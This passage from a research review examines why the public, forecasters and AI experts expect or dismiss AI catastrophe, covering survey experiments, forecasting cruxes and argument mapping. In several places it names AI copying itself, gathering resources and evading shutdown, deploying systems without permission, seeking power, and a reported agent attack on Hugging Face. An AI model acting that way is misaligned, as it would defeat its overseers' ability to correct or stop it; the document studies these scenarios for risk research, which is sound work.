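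UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, taken separately, only the 2060 group was significantly more worried. This does not fit well with capability extrapolation, since an earlier arrival should be more alarming. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. A reader in March 2024 who dismissed the 2026 forecast would not have changed her view of AI's future, so her answers would not show whether expecting AI sooner makes people more worried.

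The experiment also measured fear for jobs, not fear of catastrophe. With about 610 people in each group, it had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between groups told different dates only if that difference was about 0.16 standard deviations or more. Because it surveyed people only once, it could not show how long any change lasted. Researchers could still easily reuse Menon and Zhang's design with a question about extinction, provided they also asked people when they now expected advanced AI.

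News about present abilities can affect trust as well as forecasts. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports a spring 2024 experiment in which 1,491 US adults read short texts about advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. They were randomly assigned to read either about AI, including GPT-4's language abilities and an algorithm that detects cervical cancer, or about other science in the same fields. People trusted the AI advances less than the other advances, and in linguistics fear was the most important of the reasons that Nikolova and Angrisani examined.

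This suggests that people may react to an impressive result with both fear and distrust, so experimenters who present evidence of progress cannot assume that trust stays the same. It does not show that the AI texts lowered anybody's trust in AI, because the two groups rated different inventions. The experiment also included no questions about AI companies or catastrophe.

### Who builds AI and who checks it

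The experiments described here that varied what people were told about AI developers measured acceptance, trust or policy preferences. None measured whether people expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

Medicine provides the clearest results on outside approval. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports an experiment that varied what people were told about a medical AI device. The odds that a person would intend to use the device were 1.73 times as high if the text mentioned regulatory approval, 1.59 times as high if it described high rather than low performance, and 1.47 times as high if it mentioned oversight by a health professional. Approval encouraged people at least as much as good performance did. Applying this result to catastrophe is risky, because a more capable medical device is usually a better one, but someone who fears loss of control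 may find a more capable general AI more dangerous.

Certificates have a mixed record of raising trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on software that gives investment advice, reviews studies in which labels had no effect on trust, including labels that certified AI. Seals of approval did raise trust in online shops. One proposed explanation is that labels help only when people already consider a system fairly untrustworthy. If that also holds for AI companies, audits could have a large effect, because most Americans distrust the companies' leaders.

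*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people compare pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Some proposals put government authorities in charge, and others let technology firms regulate themselves. The proposals also differ in whether they aim at safety or innovation and whether the rules are national or international. The experiment measures which proposal people prefer, but someone could choose government regulation because she worries about biased policing, without thinking about extinction.

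One experiment did measure fear. According to Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 635 Chinese adults read about visible or invisible AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. But people can fear AI for many reasons other than catastrophe, and the experiment presented AI companies as sources of messages rather than as builders of dangerous systems. Each of the twelve combinations of risk type and source also had only about 53 people, too few to detect modest differences between groups.

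None of these experiments covers company misconduct or legal liability. Policy support and willingness to use AI are also poor measures of whether people expect catastrophe, because they can change separately from beliefs about risk. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes an experiment in which some of the 993 respondents were told that AI tools could erode quantitative reasoning skills. This information made their beliefs about AI's effects 0.43 standard deviations more negative and increased their support for collective restrictions, but had almost no effect on their demand for the tools.

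### What else a text tells its readers

Random assignment can show that a text changed people's minds, but not which part of it did. A report that AI can now complete a week's work may also suggest to readers that companies are rushing. When the source is a famous scientist, readers may respond more to the scientist's reputation or alarm than to the facts.

Message tests in the summer of 2026 show how hard these influences are to separate. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people recorded their reactions to messages about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, and participants found catastrophic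 risks much more plausible.

The attack alone fits several explanations. The message then called for regulation on the grounds that companies were not taking safety seriously, so it combined evidence of capability with criticism of developers. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the two versions at random. The second version may well have been more persuasive, but the tests cannot show why.

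The conservatives' reaction in July also suggests that distrust can reduce fear, since someone who distrusts AI executives may dismiss their warnings as hype. Similarly, in the Observatory's 2023 data, news articles and videos generally had more effect when more people trusted the outlet. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55 to 62 percent for Fox News. An experimenter who attributes a warning to an AI company could therefore find that distrust lowers the expectation of catastrophe, even if distrust raises it in other circumstances.

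Expert authority may also be less persuasive than campaigners assume. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal survey of the American public, found that the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's probability of doom. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as the speed of change, followed by arguments about dangerous new AI agents. This fits the view that people worry about human failure at least as much as about intelligent machines, though none of the findings are about AI companies in particular. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an AI-written summary, the average increase was only 1.3 percent when no counterarguments followed. When counterarguments did follow, people lowered their estimates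 more often than they raised them.

Even a single argument can combine several explanations. One argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is that humans will build highly competent AI agents but will not work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. A reader who becomes more worried could have accepted the claim about competence, the claim about control, or both. It is also hard to tell what caused any change in readers' views in reading experiments with AI experts, such as the one in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, when the passages differ in author, argument and vividness.

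Outside experiments, the effects of different kinds of news are also hard to separate. The Existential Risk Observatory regularly asks people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction and counts those who mention AI, robots or computers, as its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* explains. The share has since reached 34 percent. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* suggests that both accelerating capabilities and the summer's incidents with rogue AI may have caused the increase.

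### The missing two-by-two experiment

A better experiment would vary evidence about progress and evidence about accountability independently. Each person would read one of four randomly assigned texts, describing either fast or slow progress and either strong or weak outside accountability. People would then estimate the probability of catastrophe and, separately, each factor in the formula for loss of control: C (capable AI is built), D (ordinary care cannot control it) and F (extraordinary care or stopping fails).

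Researchers can vary the texts without deceiving anyone. METR found a shorter doubling time for recent years than for its whole series, so one text could emphasize the recent acceleration and another the slower long-term trend. To vary accountability, some people could read about a plan for AI development in which inspectors can halt a project, and others about a plan in which companies decide what inspectors see. All the texts should have the same length, tone and source, and none should predict catastrophe or quote a worried expert.

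The questions for D and F have to be conditional, as in the formula. Their wording could start from the questions about control and about safety and profits in the 2023 survey by Bullock and colleagues. Half the participants should give their overall probability of catastrophe first, in case answering the three detailed questions changes it.

The necessary sample depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a main effect of d standard deviations, with the usual 5 percent significance level, the total number of participants is

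N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

A main effect is the average effect of one kind of evidence across both versions of the other. Detecting a main effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 3,100 people. An interaction is the effect of reading about weak accountability among people who read about fast progress, minus its effect among people who read about slow progress. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about 12,500 people, four times as many, because it compares four small groups rather than two large ones. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, with 4,800 people, would have been large enough to detect the main effects but not the interaction.

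Even 12,500 people might be too few. Suppose that the text about fast progress raises C from 0.4 to 0.6, the text about weak accountability raises F from 0.3 to 0.5, and D stays at 0.4. The formula then gives these probabilities of catastrophe:

| | Strong accountability | Weak accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| Fast progress | 7.2% | 12.0% |

Weak accountability adds 3.2 points when progress is slow and 4.8 points when it is fast, so the interaction is 1.6 points. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the interaction would be 0.064 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 31,000 people. The main effects would be 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations, so 3,100 people would be enough to detect both. A research team with a limited budget should probably focus on the main effects and on the changes in C, D and F.

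Asking people for the probability before they read the texts, as well as after, would make the estimates more precise. If their first and second answers had a correlation of 0.7, detecting an interaction of 0.1 standard deviations would take only about 6,400 people instead of 12,500. But the first question might give away the purpose of the study. Researchers should also question everyone again a month later. If a main effect of 0.1 standard deviations had halved by then, about 12,500 people would have to return for researchers to detect what was left.

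The table shows how different results would bear on the explanations.

| Result | What it would favor |
|---|---|
| Fast progress raises C and the probability of catastrophe, while weak accountability raises F but hardly changes the probability | Capability extrapolation |
| Weak accountability raises F and the probability of catastrophe, while fast progress raises C but hardly changes the probability | Developer distrust |
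| Both raise the probability, and accountability matters more when progress is fast | Both explanations, combined roughly as in the formula |
| Fast progress raises the probability mainly through F | Distrust, because people take speed as a sign of recklessness |
| Either text raises the probability mainly through D | Control difficulty |
| C and F change, but the probability does not | A rival explanation, such as general pessimism, or a very low D |
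| Neither C nor F changes | No explanation, because the texts did not persuade people |

The two main effects would not be directly comparable, because one text might be more persuasive than the other. If the text about progress raised C by 20 points and the text about accountability raised F by only five, the progress text could have the larger effect just because it shifted C more. A fairer comparison would measure how much the probability of catastrophe changed for a given proportional change in C or F.

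The experiment would show what changes people's expectations now, but not what first caused them. Someone who became afraid because of a film, for example, could still respond to a text about audits.

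## Forecasters and AI experts

Forecasters can say how much a particular event would change their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Their answers show how far they rely on expectations about capability, control and conduct. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, collected such answers from people who strongly disagreed about AI.

### The tournament and its follow-up

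The Forecasting Research Institute had discovered the disagreement a year earlier in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much, although the organizers rewarded persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues add in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the two groups often agreed about near-term AI developments.

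Some readers blamed the format. In July 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and could not absorb them in a few months while also discussing a dozen other topics. The institute had already run a follow-up devoted entirely to AI that April and May. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The researchers later published a version of the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

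The 22 participants were split into two groups of 11. The skeptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts who had put extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had given good reasons. For the concerned group, the researchers looked for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists who would probably put the risk above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. Because the researchers chose participants for their differing views on this risk, the large gap between the groups does not show how much experts in general disagree.

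Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent, in which both had to summarize the other's views. The skeptics could also question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

| Group | Median risk at start | Median at end | Average at start | Average at end | Range at end |
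|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After two months, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. This probably wasn't due to misunderstanding, since each side could summarize the other's main arguments well. But a commenter on the institute's announcement noticed that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

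The estimates cover only extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly for this reason, after coming to think a takeover was more likely than extinction. But the definition accounts for little of the disagreement. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32 percent and 1 percent.

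### Calculating the value of a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's forecast on a larger question. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most about events that could happen by 2030. They chose 33 to forecast in about ten minutes each, and spent about an hour on each of four questions.

For every crux, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen, P(C), and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did, P(U|C). With their overall estimate, P(U), this determines the risk if the event does not happen:

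P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate of the risk to 28 percent if that happened. To be consistent, she would have to lower it to 15.7 percent if it did not.

The value of information measures how far a person expects to move, on average, after learning the answer. The published values fit this formula, with logarithms to base 10:

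Value = P(C) × d[P(U|C), P(U)] + [1 − P(C)] × d[P(U|not C), P(U)]

where d(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The quantity d measures the distance between a new probability q and an old probability p. The logarithms give changes in very small probabilities more weight than subtraction would. For Alice, d is about 0.0080 if the event happens and 0.0027 if it does not, so the value is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

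That number is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers compared it with the maximum possible value, which Alice would get from learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. That maximum is about 0.217, and her crux is worth about 2.1 percent of it.

A crux can have a low value because the event would hardly change a person's mind or because she is almost certain whether it will happen. A low estimate of the risk also limits how much a skeptic can expect to change her mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that she will later put it at 1 percent, because that possibility alone would raise her present estimate above 0.1 percent.

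### The cruxes that ranked highest

The table lists the questions answerable by 2030 that have the highest value for each group. The last column shows which explanations each question is relevant to. All figures are medians, and those in one row may come from different people, so they do not fit the formulas exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Share of maximum value | Kind |
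|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concerned group** | | | | | |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.4% | Opinion of peers, probably about control |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.0% | Conduct of governments |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.4% | Capability and control |
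| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.5% | Control |
| **Skeptical group** | | | | | |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.2% | Opinion of peers |
| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% | Capability, though not only of AI |
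| AI changes or heavily influences an election result on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.03% | Capability and control |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.04% | Control and conduct of developers |
| The US and China join an international AI safety organization | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.03% | Conduct of governments |

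The METR question would also rank second for the skeptics, at 0.90 percent, if the ranking used the share of the maximum. The question deserves its prominence because both sides cared about the answer. The skeptics doubted theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would worry a little less if years passed without one.

Questions only about AI's abilities had lower values. In the concerned group, a question about AI's coding ability had a median value of 0.48 percent of the maximum, and one about a robot assembling a complicated model car had 0.46 percent. Among skeptics, the median for both was zero. Neither group would change its estimate if it learned that AI had written successful apps and published review articles, or that US economic growth had averaged 4 percent.

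Capability can still matter to the concerned group despite the low scores. They already thought the coding milestone 65 percent likely, and their median risk was 25 percent if AI reached it and 16 percent if it did not. Slower development would also reassure them. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, their median estimate would be 10 percent, compared with 26 percent if it did not fall that far. Their high estimates evidently depend on continued progress, much as person A's did in the earlier example, even though progress was not their main disagreement with the skeptics.

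They also put the risk at 18 percent if governments adopted the AI regulation described in one of the longer questions, and at 28 percent if governments did not. All 11 would be less worried after such regulation, even though a new law could also have been a bad sign if governments passed it only after a frightening accident.

The conduct of AI companies hardly features in the ranking, possibly because of the choice of questions. None of the highest-ranked questions is about whether a company will hide a safety problem, break a promise or release a system against its own staff's advice, so participants who feared such conduct would have had little opportunity to show it.

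### Similar capability forecasts, different risks

The two groups gave almost the same chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100. The researchers defined this as AI that outperforms people at the thinking involved in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic put the chance at 90 percent and the median concerned participant at 88 percent. For catastrophe by the same date, the median skeptic's final estimate was 0.12 percent and the median concerned participant's was 20 percent.

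If only powerful AI could cause such a catastrophe, these figures imply that the skeptics put the risk given powerful AI at about 0.13 percent and the concerned group puts it at about 23 percent. Their forecasts of powerful AI explain none of this roughly 170-fold difference. This is strong evidence against the idea that people expect catastrophe simply because they expect AI to match or exceed human abilities.

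But people who agree about that milestone can disagree about what comes after it. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen. The skeptics expected some important tasks to need people for a long time and robotics to advance more slowly than software. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4 percent in the concerned group.

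The groups disagreed just as sharply about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070. The median forecast was 43 percent in the concerned group and 2 percent among the skeptics, and the highest skeptic forecast was below the lowest concerned one. Different forecasts of capability could therefore still explain part of the disagreement about catastrophe, if the danger comes from AI far beyond human level.

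The conditional forecasts show how large that part might be. If the groups disagreed only about capability, they should give similar estimates when they assume the same progress.

| Assumption | Kind | Concerned | Skeptical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (final estimates) | | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| World economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 | Capability | 26% | 0.50% | 52 |
| AI writes better AI-writing software and deploys it without permission | Capability and control | 30% | 0.21% | 143 |
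| METR finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | Capability and control | 25% | 1.00% | 25 |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | Control | 2% | 0.10% | 20 |
| Governments adopt AI regulation | Conduct of governments | 18% | 0.10% | 180 |

Even if both groups assumed explosive growth, the concerned group would think catastrophe 52 times as likely as the skeptics would. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the original difference would remain. Assuming such growth, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimates of the risk, some because it would mean that AI had become very powerful. Eight would lower theirs, because people might have found a way to control AI well enough to profit from it.

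The ratio between the two groups' estimates shrinks most after a theoretical solution to alignment. The concerned group's estimate would fall almost to the skeptics' level, while the median skeptic's would not change. A simple reading is that the concerned group's high estimates depend on the belief that AI is hard to control, which the skeptics never accepted. That reading may exaggerate the role of control, because experts chosen by the concerned group were to judge whether a solution had been found, and the skeptics might have ignored their verdict for that reason alone.

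The METR finding would narrow the ratio in the opposite way, by making the median skeptic ten times as worried, but the gap in percentage points would widen. The researchers still expected the question to reduce disagreement, mainly because both groups thought such a finding unlikely and its absence would reassure the concerned group. They expected the answer to shrink the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about one point.

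The groups also differed much more about loss of control than about misuse. The concerned group gave a 12 percent chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, 600 times the skeptics' figure of 0.02 percent. The medians for extinction caused by human misuse of AI were 0.5 and 0.03 percent, a 17-fold difference. The skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group that misuse would cause a large fall in human well-being (4 percent compared with 2 percent). If the skeptics merely had more faith in technology or in human nature, they would presumably have been calmer about misuse too.

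Many skeptics did not consider the danger small. One, whom the researchers call Gus, said his group regarded a 1 percent risk as high. The median skeptic gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, compared with 40 percent for the concerned group. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the skeptics expected most of it later.

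### Whether anyone will respond in time

Rosenberg and colleagues sorted most of the written arguments into four disagreements: how soon AI will become capable enough, how often it will have goals that lead it to kill everyone, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well people will respond. The last is the closest to distrust of developers.

Several concerned participants criticized the companies directly. One, Teshi, wrote that the leading laboratories were reckless and did not take straightforward safety measures available to them. Riley argued that a company that develops dangerous AI keeps the profits if all goes well but shares the losses with everyone if it does not. Even without bad motives, it may therefore accept a small chance of catastrophe for a larger chance of great wealth, unless somebody coordinates the companies.

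The skeptics included this argument among the best on the other side, but they expected other people to make up for the companies' lack of caution. Some thought that governments, testers and hostile hackers would find problems early, and James compared humanity's reaction to an immune system fighting off an infection. The concerned group replied that regulation usually comes years after the first accidents, and that governments had responded poorly to nuclear weapons and climate change.

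Low confidence in safeguards did not by itself produce a high estimate of risk. In one call, the skeptic Blake said that existing safeguards did not look sufficient and that he did not know whether people would invent better ones in time. He still put the risk of catastrophe at only about 0.2 percent, which baffled his opponent, Wesley. Wesley thought humanity would be fine if researchers solved two technical problems: supervising systems more capable than people and preventing those systems from deceiving their developers. Otherwise, he thought the chances were about even.

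Blake's reason was that the world is complex and rarely follows a theory. Wesley asked why nearly all of the unforeseen outcomes should be good ones. Much of the wider disagreement took this form. Skeptics thought extinction would require a long chain of unlikely events, while concerned participants thought survival would. Neither capability extrapolation nor distrust of developers explains these different starting points.

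Trust in other people's reasoning also mattered. Asked how they would respond if alignment researchers became half as worried, seven of the nine skeptics who answered said they would not change their estimates, and the other two said they would become less worried. Each group's most valuable crux for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably treat a change of mind by someone whose reasoning they respect as a sign of important new evidence, rather than merely conform. An expert's warning may therefore have little effect on people who distrust that expert's way of thinking, even if they have no complaint about AI companies.

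### Field's survey of AI experts

The adversarial collaboration was unusually deep but very small. In a survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts more directly what they believed about AI. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10 percent responded. People already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer, so the shares below are uncertain estimates for experts in general.

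Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share of all who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
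| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
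| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' averages are all consistent with a sample of seven people, most of whom came from one fellowship program in Cambridge. Their answers suggest that both technological explanations matter. They were much more confident than academics that existing methods could produce AGI, and much less confident that people could turn off a misbehaving AI. Unlike the skeptics and concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration, these two groups disagreed about whether very capable AI was coming. A comparison with only seven people on one side can't show which difference matters more.

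The last two rows add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of experts apparently thought both that people overstate catastrophic risks and that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Like many members of the public, they could think a danger deserved some priority without considering it likely.

Field found two clusters of beliefs, one about AI as a controllable tool and the other about AI as an uncontrollable agent. In the first cluster, people who thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that humans could switch them off and that others overstated the risks, and they wanted AGI sooner. In the second, people who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to believe that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

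The clusters show that some beliefs tend to occur together, but not that experts form two separate camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25, a threshold low enough that many people could hold beliefs from both clusters. Several of the statements also nearly imply one another. For example, someone who thinks AI can always be switched off has an obvious reason to think the risks are overstated.

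Field's other main finding concerns the experts' familiarity with instrumental convergence, the technical name for the earlier point that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to keep itself running and gather resources. Only 21 percent of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. Those more familiar with it tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, which means the two measures shared about 5 percent of their variance. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.40 to −0.05.

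Among experts who knew about scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI more capable than people, 15 percent agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the other experts. Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read that research, and safety researchers know the terms from their work.

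The adversarial collaboration gives direct reason to doubt that ignorance explains much skepticism. The skeptics who took part read the arguments, questioned specialists and explained the opposing case well, yet their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. They were few and chosen for their skepticism, so learning the arguments could still change the minds of experts who have never considered them.

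Field tried a brief version of such teaching. He randomly assigned participants to read a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or one from a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterward, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per passage. A simple comparison of two groups that small would usually miss any difference below about 0.6 standard deviations, so the passages may have had an effect that the study did not detect.

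The written comments show why a growth curve may not persuade an expert. One participant complained that the assigned passage extrapolated "naively from a graph." Another compared it with the old argument that computers would reach human intelligence once their chips had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. Both rejected the projection itself, so faster progress along the same curve might not persuade them either.

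Another participant thought the real danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI destroying humanity. Like Gebru and many Americans, this participant distrusts companies without expecting extinction. It is unclear how common this combination is among experts, because none of the nine statements mentions trust in AI companies. Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers often raised in earlier interviews about the case for existential risk. This was a sensible way to study skepticism, but it gave participants little chance to explain why they might be afraid.

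### Changed forecasts as a test

Surprising progress should raise the catastrophe estimates of forecasters who extrapolate from AI capabilities, and signs of greater care should lower the estimates of those who rely on views about how people will handle AI. The spring of 2023 was a small test of this, because OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and politicians were beginning to respond.

Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and none raised them. Three of the six gave policy responses as the reason. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because public attention and a statement by leading figures in the field made a slowdown seem more likely. Another went from 21 to 18 percent after deciding that the European Union and the United States would probably adopt useful regulation.

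For these three people, news about how society would respond outweighed news about capability. It is less clear what the other eight thought of GPT-4. They may have expected a model about that good, in which case even a forecaster who relied entirely on capability would have had no reason to change their forecast. All of them had also spent two months talking to skeptics, but only one gave a reason that sounds like the skeptics' influence. That person cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

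In the 2022 tournament, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in 2025, earlier than either group had expected.

The skeptics' conditional forecasts suggest that such surprises would barely change their estimates of catastrophic risk. The median skeptic would put the risk at 0.12 percent if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, and at 0.10 percent if it did not. So skeptics whose estimates stay low while AI improves quickly have not necessarily overlooked the progress, because they said in advance that most of it would matter little to them.

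They would react more strongly to signs that AI was escaping control. One crux is whether a developer tries to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it engages in power-seeking behavior, which the researchers say includes hacking on its own initiative. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents looks similar, but stopping the agents in one test may not count as disabling the system. If it does count, the 2023 forecasts imply a median risk estimate of 30 percent among the concerned group and 0.20 percent among the skeptics.

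However, people may not change their minds in the way they predict. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on a question about AI killing increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe after such events was 37 percent. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17 percent. Individual answers to that question ranged from 6 to 90 percent. Some apparently thought early disasters would provoke a strong response, while others thought the disasters would show that the response had already failed.

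Repeated surveys can show whether experts change their estimates, if they reach the same people each time. AI Impacts surveys thousands of authors who publish at NeurIPS, and Field notes that about 40 percent of them gave more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes. When the respondents change between surveys, a higher figure could mean that experts became more worried or that more worried experts replied. Researchers also need to ask the same people when they expect advanced AI. If people came to expect it sooner but their estimates of catastrophe stayed the same, capability extrapolation would poorly explain those estimates.

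Conditional forecasts could also test how much people's fear of catastrophe depends on distrust of developers. Researchers could ask forecasters for the probability of catastrophe if, by 2030, a leading AI company has concealed a serious safety failure, and again if independent inspectors have gained the power to stop that company's most dangerous projects. Nearly identical answers would indicate that the forecasters' fear had little to do with whether the company could be trusted.

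## The reasons people give

We can learn more directly why people expect catastrophe by examining their arguments. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, on which researchers, executives and writers talk for two to three hours. They released the study in December 2025 and revised it the following September. It covers 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026, apart from two that were unavailable.

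### Taking an argument apart

The models first summarized what each guest thought about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation, then broke each summary into conclusions and the chains of linked premises that support them. At each stage, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude worked separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. They found 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. Most were supported by a single chain, and a typical chain had four to seven premises.

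Every premise belongs to one of five types.

| Type | What it claims | Example from the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Current fact | Something is or was the case | Companies train AI on computers connected to the internet |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal claim | One thing leads to another | Good AI systems can be used to stop rogue ones |
| Definition | What a term covers | Controlling superintelligence forever amounts to building a perpetual safety machine |
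| Value judgment | Something is good or bad | Destroying the foundations of society would be terrible |

The models also filled in premises that guests left unstated, assuming that each guest meant the argument to be coherent. About three-quarters of the conclusions needed at least one such addition. Guests left 42.5 percent of value judgments and 32.3 percent of causal claims unstated, but only about 9 percent of current facts. Someone who takes it for granted that companies will cut corners may never say so, and the premise the models fill in is then a guess.

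The models compare an optimistic chain with a pessimistic one to find where two guests disagree. They first check whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they look for claims in the two chains that contradict each other. A contradiction is a root disagreement if it would remain no matter which of the others the guests settled.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that people overstate AI's catastrophic risks, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. The models found seven contradictions between their arguments. These come from three disagreements, over how fast AI will progress, whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether past success with countermeasures is evidence about a danger that allows no second chance. Four of the seven contradictions depend on whether AI will improve gradually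 enough for safety measures to keep up. In one of these, LeCun likens AI to jet engines, which engineers refined over decades, while Yampolskiy likens safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

### What separates pessimists from optimists

Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared 9,182 pairs of opposing chains and classified the conclusions as contradictory in 7,526 of them. The table shows the average make-up of the premises and of the root disagreements in these pairs.

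| Type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

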